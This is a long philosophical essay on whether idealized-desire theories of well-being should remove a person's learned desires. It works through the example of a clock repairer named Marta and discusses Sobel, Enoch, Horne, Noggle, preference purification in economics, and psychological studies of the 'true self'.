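Even modestly informed advisers seem unlikely to all agree. Sobel's first objection in 1994 was that a person's outlook changes over time, so her informed outlook will change too. Marta at 25 and Marta at 60 have different advisers, and crazy88 calls the result a "discordant chorus". It seems arbitrary to pick one age as the right one.

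Adding up their views isn't straightforward either. Say the adviser based on Marta at 25 gives a life abroad 6 and a life at home 4, while the adviser based on Marta at 60 gives them 3 and 8. The life at home wins 12 to 9. But we don't know that a point means the same to both advisers. If we triple the younger adviser's scores, which doesn't change her preferences, the life abroad wins 21 to 20.

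A commenter on gwern's summary argues that a theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness needn't classify every head. If some of Marta's informed selves recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither is better for her. This seems right for close cases. Another commenter offers an easy case, in which Alice spends the day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. But a theory that could rank only cases this clear wouldn't help with most of the choices people find difficult.

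A person can also have several ideal advisers at the same time. David Velleman pointed out in a 1988 article on Brandt that a person's psychology would have to change greatly for her to know everything, and that many different changes would make this possible. Each might leave her with different wants. *Too many cooks* (Horne 2022) develops a similar problem using the example of Greenie, who wants health, happiness, good relationships and interesting work, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. An ideal version of her might be a conservationist, a marine biologist or a banker who invests in green technology. Another might be a violent eco-terrorist who finds her work meaningful and is devoted to her comrades. The terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life and the conservationist is horrified by the terrorist, yet both are informed, coherent versions of Greenie.

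Horne rejects choosing the ideal self who keeps the most of Greenie's present desires. Closeness can be measured in many ways, such as by the number of desires kept, their strength or how long she has had them. And if her present desires have no special authority, which is why we idealized them, it is unclear why staying close to them should count in an ideal self's favour. Horne thinks each ideal self is equally Greenie. A vote among them might produce a verdict, but she might have no motive to follow it.

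Horne proposes instead that a person should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do. Her chosen ideal self is the one she would choose to be if she knew about them all. Horne compares this choice to appointing a trustee. The ideal self has authority over Greenie's life because Greenie would give it to her, and she doesn't just carry out Greenie's present wishes. An obvious objection is that the actual Greenie, who would be choosing, is the ignorant and muddled person the idealization was supposed to correct. Horne replies that the choice can be left to her because all the candidates are already informed and coherent.

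The proposal also offers an answer to "So what?", because the adviser's authority comes partly from the person she advises. Horne admits that a person might find all of her ideal selves remote and unappealing, but thinks this would be rare because they develop from her own desires and values.

Stripping could make Marta's advisers at different ages more alike, since much of the difference between 25 and 60 comes from what she learned in between. But it also creates new ways for them to differ, because someone has to decide which desires count as acquired and how long to keep treating them. Don Loeb, another critic of full-information accounts, observed that repeating an experience enough times can leave a person bored, bitter or indifferent. Brandt's method depends on repetition, so ten sessions might produce an adviser who still likes clocks a little, while a hundred might produce one who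 can't stand them.

If Marta could choose her own trustee, she would probably choose an adviser who shares her love of clocks, and the clock repairer who hated her old job might choose one who doesn't. But they can make these choices only if the theorist allows both kinds of adviser as candidates. If an ideal adviser must be stripped of acquired desires, Marta can choose only among advisers who don't care about clocks. Horne's reassurance then no longer holds, because the candidates are no longer based on everything she values.

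## Does the case for informing desires also support removing learned ones?

A theorist who lets Marta consult only advisers who lack her acquired desires owes her a reason. Nobody objects to correcting the desire of the woman with the bleach, and the theorist might say that removing Marta's love of clocks only takes that kind of correction further. Whether that is true depends on why subjectivists correct desires at all, and the philosopher David Enoch argues that most of them have no good reason to.

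### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch uses the example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge and clean their watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, so accuracy would be no reason to charge it. Subjectivists think that our desires make things good for us, much as this second watch would determine the time, so Enoch asks why they should want to improve the desires.

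Sobel's reply to Enoch examines four rationales for informing desires that Enoch considers on the subjectivist's behalf. The natural one is that informed desires are more reliable, as a watch is when it is charged. But desires can be reliable about a person's good only if that good exists independently of them, which subjectivists deny.

Another rationale is that idealized desires give better verdicts than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that we could invent any number of theories that give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

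David Lewis suggested a third rationale, based on how people already make up their minds. Someone unsure about moving to the coast tries to imagine living there, and trusts her desires more afterwards. Enoch thinks she does this because she assumes, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent fact about which life is better and that imagining life there clearly will help her discover it. In that case, her habit supports treating informed desires as evidence of what is good, but doesn't show that they make it good.

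Finally, a subjectivist can say that ordinary thought about value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps most of what we care about in it. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't threaten this revisionary view. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their accounts in this spirit.

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends the revisionary route by comparing reasons with colours. On his theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, when rational, she would be disposed to do it because of that fact. The science of vision gives some grounds for thinking that colours depend on perceivers, even though they seem to belong to objects. We might call lettuce green because an ordinary perceiver would judge it green in normal light. Requiring normal light doesn't commit us to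 saying that lettuce has a colour independently of anyone who could see it. This seems a good answer to the watch, since it shows that a response can help to make something true and still need the right conditions.

Jurjako also denies that ordinary people are clearly committed to independent values, citing studies of how they judge moral questions. He thinks the main justification for idealizing is that a theory must leave room for people to be wrong about their reasons.

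A theory could leave room for people to be wrong about their good by correcting their desires arbitrarily. If it discounted every desire acquired on a Tuesday, for example, people could be wrong because they wouldn't always remember which desires those were. The need to allow for mistakes is therefore a reason to have some correction, but it doesn't determine whether to inform Marta or remove her learned desires.

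The revisionary route gives a little more support for removing learned desires, because people do sometimes ask whether they want something only because their parents wanted it. A theory that keeps most of ordinary thought about value should probably keep this question. But few people think a retired carpenter should distrust his love of wood because he acquired it at work.

### What the ice cream would taste like

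Sobel thinks that Enoch has overlooked the best rationale for idealization. He also doubts that subjectivists chose idealization to get the verdicts they already wanted. What a fully informed person would want is notoriously hard to know, so anyone choosing a theory for its verdicts would have picked something more predictable.

He then describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. She cleanses her palate between flavours and is equally hungry for each. The testers vary the order, in case the toothpaste she used that morning affects the first spoonful. They can also run the test double-blind, so that nobody can steer it towards a particular flavour. All these precautions help her learn accurately what each ice cream is like.

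As with the watch, there is an independent fact here, but it is about how the flavours taste to her. The testers don't need to believe that pistachio is the flavour she ought to like. Sobel says that in larger choices, too, information shows a person what her options would really be like, and her desires then determine which is better for her.

Sobel also regards an informed desire as more truly a desire for its object, because we want an option as we understand it. The woman is attracted to her high school sweetheart by the marriage she imagines, which she wouldn't get.

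In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replies to Sobel that idealizers still need to defend their view. He again starts by observing that philosophers who explain normative facts by our responses rarely count all our actual responses, but privilege some of them. One could ask Sobel why an accurate desire should count for more than an inaccurate one if wanting alone makes things good. Sobel can answer that the inaccurate desire isn't, in the relevant sense, a desire for what the person would get. That answer is reasonable, but it justifies privileging desires only because of how they relate to their objects.

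In his original article, Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because the worry about alienation concerns the actual person. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because she hasn't tried it. People ask locals where to eat, and it would be odd to avoid asking on the grounds that any desires formed after hearing the answer would be alien. Counting all actual desires would also mean counting those a person already feels alienated from.

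This defence depends on people being comfortable with the desires they would have if they knew more. Sobel says that they typically are, and the restaurant case supports this. But a visitor who asks a local where to eat wants information, and would be surprised if the local offered to remove one of her learned tastes, such as her taste for garlic.

### Learning about clocks and learning about Marta

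Sobel's rationale justifies telling Marta about the *object* of her desire, such as what repairing clocks is like and what it will do to her eyes. How she came to love clocks concerns the desire's *origin*. Her afternoon at the workbench would be the same if she had picked up the hobby from an aunt, so learning that it began with wages doesn't correct her picture of what repairing clocks is like.

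A theorist could compare acquired desires to the toothpaste, because they too are left over from something else and affect how things seem to Marta now. But the testers remove the toothpaste because it won't usually be there when the person eats ice cream, whereas Marta's love of clocks will be there when she repairs one on Saturday. Suppose a man has come to like coffee ice cream through years of drinking coffee. If the testers could give him back the palate he had at six, they would learn which flavour he liked before he drank coffee, but that wouldn't help him choose a flavour now.

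Sobel says that his rationale supports an idealization only to the extent that it can promise an accurate forecast. Removing Marta's desire to repair clocks may make the forecast less accurate, because her love of the work is part of what it is like for her. Someone who feels nothing for clocks might know that Marta loves them but find it hard to imagine how an afternoon of repairing them would feel to her. The theorist could avoid this problem by giving the idealized Marta a perfect forecast before removing her desire. But she would then have the accurate view that Sobel asks for while she still wanted to repair clocks. His rationale would support the desire she had at that point, so the theorist would need some other reason to remove it.

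A desire's origin can still be a reason to check whether the person is right about what its object is like. If a girl dislikes plumbing only because her relatives wince at it, as in one of Brandt's four kinds of mistaken desire, she may well not know what plumbing is like. The obvious remedy is to let her try it. If she still dislikes it after a month of fitting pipes, Sobel's rationale gives us no reason to discount her dislike for having come from her relatives.

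Sobel mentions a different, Humean rationale that does cover facts about the origins of desires. On this view, desires can't be true or false, so reason can improve them only by supplying true beliefs. A person whose desires respond to all the facts, including where those desires came from, is therefore as rational as she can be. Sobel sets this rationale aside because it doesn't match what leading subjectivists asked for. Bernard Williams, for example, required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis required only that she imagine her options accurately.

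A theorist who wants Marta to think about her old wages would do better with the Humean rationale than with Sobel's. But the Humean rationale supports only telling her about the wages. If she knows the facts and still wants to repair clocks, it gives the theorist no reason to repeat them until she loses that desire, or to discount the desire if she doesn't.

### Alfred's puppy and Betty's cause

Carlsmith, who imagined galaxy Joe, also lists eight cases in which it seems attractive to correct what a person values. The cases show how much people expect idealization to correct, though not all of them are about the person's own good. The last column of the table shows whether Sobel's rationale would justify each correction.

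| Case | What leads to the change | Does Sobel's rationale cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy | He learns that it is a simple robot with no consciousness, made by mischievous aliens | Yes |
| Betty feels passionate about a cause | She learns that her passion comes from wanting to impress a friend and fit in | Not obviously |
| Cindy tries to increase average utility | She learns that this has strange implications, and switches to total utility | Partly, since she understands her aim better |
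| Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano | He vividly imagines the lives that the money could save from malaria | Yes |
| Ernesto must cut off his hand to escape from under a boulder, but really doesn't want to | He steps back and reflects calmly | Partly, if fear distorts his view of the options |
| Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | She notices that she is paying to trade holidays in a circle | No, since she may know all three cities well |
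| Giovanni would ruin a suit to save a drowning child but not forgo one to save a distant child, and sees no relevant difference | He has to give up one of these views, and decides that there is a difference after all | No |
| Harriet wants a colleague to suffer | She wishes that she didn't | No |

Carlsmith thinks Alfred's case is basically the only one that involves a straightforward mistake about means. Alfred takes the robot to the park to make a puppy happy, but there is no puppy. We can correct him without changing what he cares about. Carlsmith sometimes wonders whether idealization appeals to people partly because they mistake it for this familiar kind of correction.

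Sobel's rationale goes further than Alfred's case, because on his view information can change what a person wants for its own sake. Denny may have known all along how many lives the money would save, but he hadn't pictured them. Hubin would give information a smaller role, counting a person's actual intrinsic desires and using information only to find the means to satisfy them. Enoch objects even to this, asking why Hubin counts some actual desires and not others. A theorist who removes acquired desires faces the same question about the desires that remain.

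Betty's case comes closest to stripping. Suppose her cause is saving a wetland. She may already know everything about the wetland, so what she learns about her friend Beatrice doesn't change what she believes about it. Yet it seems reasonable for her to reconsider the cause.

One explanation is that Betty never wanted to save the wetland for its own sake. If she only wanted to impress Beatrice, and Beatrice turns out not to care about newts, then Betty is in the same position as Alfred. Or perhaps Betty does care about the wetland for itself but hates the idea of borrowing her causes from her friends. In that case, the origin of her desire matters because of something else she wants. Either way, the information affects her through her own concerns, and in Carlsmith's description Betty herself would reject the feelings.

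She might also laugh, admit that she joined because of Beatrice, and go back to counting newts. The wetland can still be part of what she values if an account only adds the knowledge of where her desire came from and leaves her response up to her. But an account that discounts desires that began as attempts to impress people excludes the wetland, whatever she thinks about it.

The same difference separates Marta from the other clock repairer, who hated her old job. Telling both women how their desires began may lead the other repairer to give up clocks, while Marta learns nothing new. These different results seem right because the women feel differently about their histories, but a rule against desires that began with pay would treat them alike.

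Even true information can remove a desire in a way that seems irrelevant. In a case that Jurjako takes from his critic Regan Reitsma, Sippy wants a gin and tonic, but his glass contains petrol. If Sippy thought hard about how a waiter might deceive him, he could become so frightened of waiters that he never wanted to drink in a bar again. Reitsma asks why Sippy's reasons should depend on what he would want after that fright rather than on what he wants now.

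Jurjako answers that Sippy's rational counterpart can take Sippy's present desires into account and advise him without going through the frightening deliberation. But Jurjako doesn't exempt any desire from revision. He says that as people reflect, they may lose or change desires they once regarded as basic, and he welcomes this.

This position fits Betty well, because reflecting on Beatrice may lead her to revise what she wants. It offers less support for removing Marta's love of clocks. If that love faded only because she had gone over her old wages a hundred times, the loss would be more like Sippy's fright, a side effect of the thinking. The distinction isn't sharp, since some fear of waiters might be a sensible response to a real risk, but Marta's old wages aren't evidence of any risk.

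### Which origins are bad?

Every desire has an origin, so a theorist who wants to discount some desires because of their origins must say which origins are bad.

Carlsmith discusses a test for telling legitimate persuasion from brainwashing, under which an influence is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. Applied to Marta, the test makes her love of clocks look suspect, because wages might just as easily have made her love mending shoes. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home towns and families in a similar way, and would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. A filter based on this test would therefore remove a man's love for his sister as well as Marta's love of clocks.

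The test makes sense for beliefs. If a speaker could have convinced you of anything, his convincing you of something is poor evidence that it is true. But if Marta's desires help to make things good for her, there is no independent truth about her good that the wages could have led her to miss. Discounting a desire because its source is unreliable treats the desire as faulty evidence of such a truth. Sobel could answer Enoch by pointing to facts about what the options are like, but a theorist who filters desires by origin can't, because Marta may already have those facts right.

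The theorist could say that a desire's origin is bad if it tends to make people want worthless things. That would give the filter a clear purpose, but a subjectivist can't accept it because it relies on a standard of worth that doesn't come from anyone's desires.

Perhaps the origin of a desire is bad if Marta herself disapproves of it. This keeps the account subjectivist, and she would keep her love of clocks because she doesn't mind how she acquired it. But Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should outrank the others, for example why Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruelty should override the cruelty. These attitudes also have origins. Betty may dislike borrowing causes from her friends because she once wanted to impress an independent-minded teacher.

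We can't choose the filter by asking which origins the idealized Marta would reject, because we need the filter before we can say what she is like. Requiring only that she approve of the filter after it has been applied to her is too weak a test. Carlsmith points out that this kind of approval is too easy to get, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. Marta without her acquired desires would probably approve too, because she would no longer care about clocks.

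Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both failed to notice that it can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. Informing a person and filtering her desires by their origin look like different roles, and a theorist could want both. Information alone sometimes seems too weak. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman love counting bathroom tiles. She soon knows exactly what counting tiles is like, so Sobel's rationale gives no reason to remove the desire. If she doesn't mind that a hypnotist caused it, her own attitudes give no reason either. Many people will still think something has gone wrong. Adaptive preferences raise the same worry, because a woman who has learned to expect very little may hear all about better lives and still not want one.

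These cases give a theorist a reason to care about where desires come from. But the theorist still has to explain what hypnosis and deprivation have in common that Marta's job at the clock shop lacked, since all three produced acquired desires.

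## Is she still the same person without her learned desires?

One way to distinguish Marta's love of clocks from a desire that a hypnotist planted is to look at how much of the rest of the person depends on it. Robert Noggle takes this approach in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, where he asks how far we can change someone in imagination before her desires become irrelevant to the original person's good.

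### From a wrench to an ideal observer

Noggle begins with a case like the glass of bleach, in which he wants a wrench only because he thinks it will do a job that it won't do. Once a desire-based theory discounts this desire, he thinks, it is hard to refuse the next corrections:

1. Cathy would love to have a cat but wrongly believes that she is allergic. The theory should count the desire that her false belief prevents.
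2. Dave is a lonely man who would be much happier with a cat, but the idea has never crossed his mind. He has no false belief to correct, so the theory must add information that he lacks.
3. Someone believes her friends when they tell her that opera would enrich her life, but she wouldn't want to go until she had heard some. She needs experience as well as information, and perhaps some musical training.
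4. Someone is too shy to enjoy being a comedian or too impatient to appreciate being a parent, and might love either if her character changed. So the theory must consider changes to her character.

The last correction needs a standard for choosing character traits. We can correct beliefs by replacing false ones with true ones, but there is no equally neutral test for traits. If Noggle became more spiritual, he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an M.B.A. We can't pick the traits that would make his life go well without already knowing what makes it go well. The theory can stay neutral only by taking into account every sort of person he could become, which requires an ideal observer who has taken up all of their points of view. Noggle draws much of this picture from Rosati's 1995 criticism of full-information accounts.

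A theorist might try to avoid the slope by returning to actual desires. Dave already wants companionship and a cat would provide it, so perhaps we don't need to imagine him wanting a cat. Noggle replies that Dave still doesn't want a cat, strictly speaking. The theorist counts the cat as good for Dave because it amounts to something he wants, but many things could amount to what a person wants. A man who would like a minor political career could have one by becoming a racist and rising to the top of the Ku Klux Klan. Unless the theorist accepts that this would be good for him, she has to say which changes to a person count as improvements, which returns her to the slope.

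Noggle thinks philosophers go too far in idealizing a person's desires because they treat desires like beliefs. Setting aside everything peculiar to her own outlook may help an inquirer find the truth, which is the same for everyone, but what makes one person well off may do nothing for another. Noggle therefore agrees with Enoch that correcting desires shouldn't be a way of detecting value. He thinks its purpose is to bring a person's less important desires into line with her most important ones.

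### The monk and the neo-Nazi

Noggle can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk, and others that would turn him into a neo-Nazi. Either man could be numerically identical to Noggle, meaning that he would be the same human being, though greatly changed. Philosophers usually have numerical identity in mind when they ask whether someone would survive teleportation.

Becoming the neo-Nazi would not preserve Noggle's integrity. A change preserves a person's integrity, in this sense, if it preserves the concerns and commitments that make her the particular person she is. Noggle says that he would be extremely distressed to learn that the neo-Nazi was in his future, and that he would feel disgust at the man, even if he had to admit that the man would be him.

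An ideal observer who considers every outlook Noggle could adopt has to include the one he would have as a neo-Nazi, and that neo-Nazi's desires then affect what is good for Noggle. We would like to exclude them, but Noggle thinks we can't do so without already assuming what is good for him. It is also unclear what the neo-Nazi would want for Noggle, because we don't know how much of Noggle's present mind the neo-Nazi should keep. Noggle compares this to guessing what he would want if he had a lobotomy.

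Marta would be numerically the same woman without her love of clocks. She would have the same body and would remember the shop. Whether she would keep her integrity depends on what clocks mean in her life, and Noggle needs a theory of the self to determine that.

### The centre and the edge

Noggle pictures a person's mind as a web, borrowing the image W. V. Quine used for beliefs. A few very general desires lie near the centre and support many others. Some of these central desires, such as those for food, love and self-esteem, are probably innate and common to everyone. Other central desires, such as a commitment to fairness or the project of raising a family, differ from person to person. Combined with beliefs about means and ends, central desires produce more particular ones, down to the desire to catch a certain train. Whims and passing moods belong at the edge, where they can come and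 go without disturbing the centre.

A person's central concerns make up her self, and they limit how far we can idealize her. We may correct her peripheral desires and beliefs as much as we like, but we have to leave her central concerns largely intact. A hypothetical desire can then count towards her good only if she could have it without changing those concerns. Dave easily passes this test because he can learn about cats and remain Dave, but the neo-Nazi does not pass.

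Noggle admits that there is no sharp line between centre and edge, so some changes will preserve a person's integrity only to a degree. This vagueness seems tolerable, because people do change by degrees, but it also means that his limit won't give a definite answer about every desire.

### Central desires that people learned

Nothing in this account requires central desires to be innate. Noggle describes a central motive as one that a person has taken as an ultimate end and built much of her other motivation around. A desire that began as a means can meet both conditions. So we have to ask separately whether someone learned a desire and whether it is central to her:

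| | Learned | Not learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Central** | A nurse's devotion to nursing, love for a particular brother, attachment to one's first language | The need for affection |
| **Peripheral** | A taste for coffee, a fondness for an advertising jingle | A passing wish to scratch an itch |

A rule that removes learned desires would remove everything in the left-hand column, including the nurse's vocation as well as the jingle, but would leave the itch.

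Childhood shows how much of a person would be lost if her learned desires were removed. Connie Rosati has written about how good parents form their children's preferences. They can't simply defer to a small child's wishes, because she has few settled ones beyond comfort, food and company. They have to introduce her to things, watch what suits her, and help her become someone who can run her own life. If they succeed, she ends up with a good that is recognizably hers and that she has because of what she learned. It would be strange to say that this learning covered up what she really wanted, since at two she had no desires either way about becoming a nurse.

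If the desires we are born with are mostly ones we share, then the desires that distinguish one person from another are mostly learned, and removing all the learned ones would leave everyone with much the same adviser. Babies differ in temperament, so the advisers wouldn't be exactly alike, and one might be bolder than another. But a bold adviser who wants food and affection is not much of a guide to whether Marta should spend her life on clocks or on nursing, and Noggle rejected the ideal observer on the grounds that well-being belongs to particular people.

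A more cautious theorist would remove only some learned desires, perhaps those that began as desires for a means. Clock repair might be a pleasant way for Marta to spend Saturday, and she would do something else if she lost interest in it. Or she might have met most of her friends through clocks, think of herself as someone who mends things, and have chosen her flat because it had room for a workbench. In the second case, Noggle's limit clearly protects her love of clocks.

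The limit also protects the first Marta's desire for her hobby more than one might expect. It allows a theorist to correct a peripheral desire in order to serve the person's central concerns. If the first Marta's hobby doesn't conflict with anything she cares about more, removing her desire for it serves no purpose. By contrast, removing an acquired taste for cigarettes would help a woman who badly wants to stay healthy.

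Noggle makes one suggestion that is more favorable to stripping. Citing his earlier work on conditioned desires and desires that aren't truly a person's own, he says in a note that he thinks such desires come from mental states cut off from the person's ordinary beliefs, and that this isolation puts them at the very edge of the web. The woman who counts bathroom tiles because of a hypnotist may have such a desire. She can't connect the counting with anything else she believes or wants, so a theorist could discount it without affecting her integrity. Marta's love of clocks also began with something like conditioning, but it is not isolated now, particularly in the version with the workbench.

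But a desire implanted by a hypnotist could also become central with time. Suppose the woman goes on counting for thirty years, writes a history of tiling and marries someone she met at a tile museum. On Noggle's account, her desire now deserves the same protection as Marta's. That may be the right result, since it would be cruel to tell her that none of this had done her any good. But then the theory rules out only desires that stay unconnected with the rest of a person's life, even when the desires come from hypnosis. Contentment learned through deprivation can be central as well, and the limit then protects it.

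### When the centre is the problem

Rosati responded to an early version of Noggle's paper with the case of Randy, who has memorized Ayn Rand's *The Virtue of Selfishness* and organized his life around her principles. Randy is lonely and very much wants friends. His family finds him rude and dogmatic, which puzzles him.

Noggle answers that Randy has two central values he can't combine. If he asks which to give up, he is partly asking what sort of person to be, which is no longer an ordinary question about his well-being. Noggle compares this to the difference between choosing a move in chess and choosing to play checkers instead. Randy can still rely on his other values to make the choice, since he can keep most of them fixed while he examines the two that clash.

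This is reasonable for Randy because he already wants friends. It is less satisfying for someone whose central commitments make her miserable and who wants nothing that conflicts with them. We would naturally say she would be better off if she changed. Noggle has to say that the changed life might be a better one to lead, by some moral or other ideal, but that it wouldn't straightforwardly be better *for her* as she is. Hawkins's verdict that medication could still be the best choice for the depressed artist seems closer to how people think about treatment.

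### Is there a rational person underneath?

Some theorists would say that Noggle misidentifies the self, and that the real person is whoever remains after we remove her errors and accidents. A version of this idea also appears in behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from the standard economic model of rational choice.

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but preferences can shift with details that shouldn't matter. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Others received the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it. Their median was $7.12, although both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which valuation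 is mistaken.

Economists often respond to inconsistent choices with preference purification, a name that comes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They treat the inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent's consistent preferences determine what is good for the person, and her actual psychology, which makes up the shell, only gets in the way. They object that economists who use this picture give a psychological explanation of the errors but no psychological account of the agent who is supposed to be free of them.

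Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who visits a cafeteria that sells cream cake and fruit and always picks whichever is at the front of the counter. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the food to suit Joe's underlying preference, so she needs to know what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. To work this out, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows everything about how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose these facts don't settle which is better, all things considered. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. If he were required to have a fixed preference, he would have to make one up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had that preference all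 along.

Purification is easier to defend where the error is plain. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when confusing tariffs lead it to pay more than it needs to for the same electricity. As with the glass of bleach, nobody has to guess at a hidden self to see what went wrong. They object to purification in cases where removing the supposed error leaves no definite preference. They describe a proposal for doctors treating an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about treatments contradict one another. The doctor would estimate how much the patient overweights losses and misjudges probabilities, reset those quantities to the values that standard decision theory recommends, and act on the resulting preferences, which the patient may never have held.

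A theorist who removes acquired desires assigns much more to the shell, including people's love for things. Joe doesn't care whether food is at the front of the counter, and would probably be embarrassed to learn how much this affects him, but Marta does care about clocks. If her love of clocks belongs to the shell, the Marta inside may have no view about clocks and concerts, just as SuperReasoner has none about cake and fruit.

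A defender can reply that purification doesn't require a little agent inside Marta. Saying what she would want under other conditions is only a hypothetical statement about her, like saying that a glass would break if it fell. Noggle considers the same defence of the ideal observer, which its supporters may call a mere picture of corrected desires. He answers that the theory still makes a person's good depend on the desires of imaginary people quite unlike her. That seems right, so the objection doesn't depend on the inner agent. Purification is in trouble if there is no definite answer about what Marta would want, or if the answer has little to do with her.

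In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded to a comment by Hausman. "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's word for the perfectly rational creature of economics textbooks. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns how her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification can rely on structural rationality without assuming an inner agent. An economist can see that a set of preferences is inconsistent without supposing that a better set lies underneath.

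This is a good answer to the charge of bad psychology. It helps less with the mug case, since a student could restore consistency by adopting either price or one in between. It also doesn't support stripping away acquired desires, because someone can consistently love clocks for their own sake after first repairing them for money.

### What people think changes a person

Ordinary people often talk as if there were an inner self, whether or not philosophers accept the idea. Psychologists have tested which changes people think would turn someone into a different person.

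Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five experiments with American participants. In the first, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after an accident. In one version he is otherwise unchanged, and in the others he loses one mental capacity. Participants rated whether the patient was still Jim on a scale from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing else had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, 3.7 when he lost either his memories of his own life or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience. On average, then, people were still slightly inclined to say that he was Jim after he had lost all his desires.

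The second experiment is closer to stripping because it dealt with traits one at a time. The researchers asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently remove one trait, and to rate how much the person would change, from 0 to 100 per cent. The average rating was 60.7 for moral traits, 51.8 for personality traits, 40.4 for desires and preferences, 39.2 for memories and 37.7 for perceptual abilities. Losing empathy scored 64.3, while losing the wish to be a doctor scored only 35.5, about the same as losing a craving for cigarettes, at 38.9.

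These two desires scored differently in another experiment, in which 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body and rated how strongly they agreed that each trait would go with it. On a seven-point scale, wanting to be a doctor scored 4.51, craving cigarettes 3.49, and honesty 5.40. People may think of a vocation as part of the soul but also think that someone could lose it without changing very much.

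In the last experiment, Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years and to rate how much various changes would alter his "true self". The average rating was 65.7 if he had become rude and 31.5 if he had come to hate fixing things. The second result is some evidence against Marta's claim that her clocks make her who she is.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people also see the true self as good. When participants were told about someone who changed for the better or the worse, for example by ceasing to be an alcoholic or by becoming one, they more often attributed the improvements to the true self. In a further study, liberals and conservatives each tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own values.

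The original samples were fairly small, at 130 and 201. Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and again found the preference for good changes, though it was weaker. With other sources of variation set aside, the kind of change accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in people's choices, down from about 39 per cent in the original study. The effect of politics was much stronger, up from 4 per cent to 35. Lee and Feldman also mention that Wong and Feldman successfully replicated Strohminger and Nichols in 2019.

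Participants had to choose whether a change came from the person's true self, from his "surface self" or from neither, and the researchers defined the surface self as the things he had learned from society or other people. That definition assumed that learned things are superficial, so the studies didn't discover that people see them that way. The replication added separate ratings from 0 to 100, so that people could credit both selves at once. According to the *Reply to decision letter #372*, written while the replication was under review, good and bad changes scored almost the same for the surface self, at 47.4 and 47.6. So although people credited the true self with good changes more than bad ones, they didn't see the good changes as less learned. Someone can apparently learn kindness from other people and still be showing who she really is.

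*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports that misanthropes also believe in a good true self, as do people in three cultures that put more weight on ties between people than American culture does. But individuals differ in how much they emphasize morality when they judge identity. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of mild psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none, in these judgments.

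### Identity and what is good for someone

These results might seem to help a theorist who wants to remove Marta's love of clocks. Most people would say she was still Marta without it, so perhaps she has no grounds to complain about her adviser.

But a thing can be good for someone without being part of who she is. In the pill experiment, losing the enjoyment of a favourite food scored only 28.4, yet eating that food can still do a person good. If Marta lost her interest in clocks, she would probably still be Marta, both numerically and in Noggle's sense, but she would have lost something that made her life better. The complaint against her adviser doesn't depend on the adviser being a different person. A close friend who had stopped liking clocks could give her the same bad advice.

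The judgements are also a poor guide to a person's good because they follow the observer's morals so closely. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe 2014) discusses similar effects in judgements about what a person values and whether she is happy. If a cruel man becomes kind, observers may say that his true self has emerged, but his cruelty may still have given him things he wanted. Noggle himself insists that a theory of well-being should allow evil people to flourish by satisfying evil desires, a possibility that observers will miss if they confuse moral improvement with an increase in well-being.

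The experiments are relevant to alienation because whether people can identify with a changed self is partly a psychological matter. They suggest that Noggle should put moral commitments nearer the centre than hobbies, and that for most people a change of tastes is not much of a threat. But the participants were judging strangers described in a sentence or two. Someone who has mended clocks for thirty years may rate the loss of her own interest quite differently from the loss of Jim's.

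### When losing a desire feels like recovery

People disown some of their learned desires. A smoker who started at fifteen to impress her friends may say that she feels like herself again when the craving goes. A man raised to be ashamed of his accent may feel the same when the shame goes. For these people, removing learned desires would bring the idealized self closer to the person they take themselves to be.

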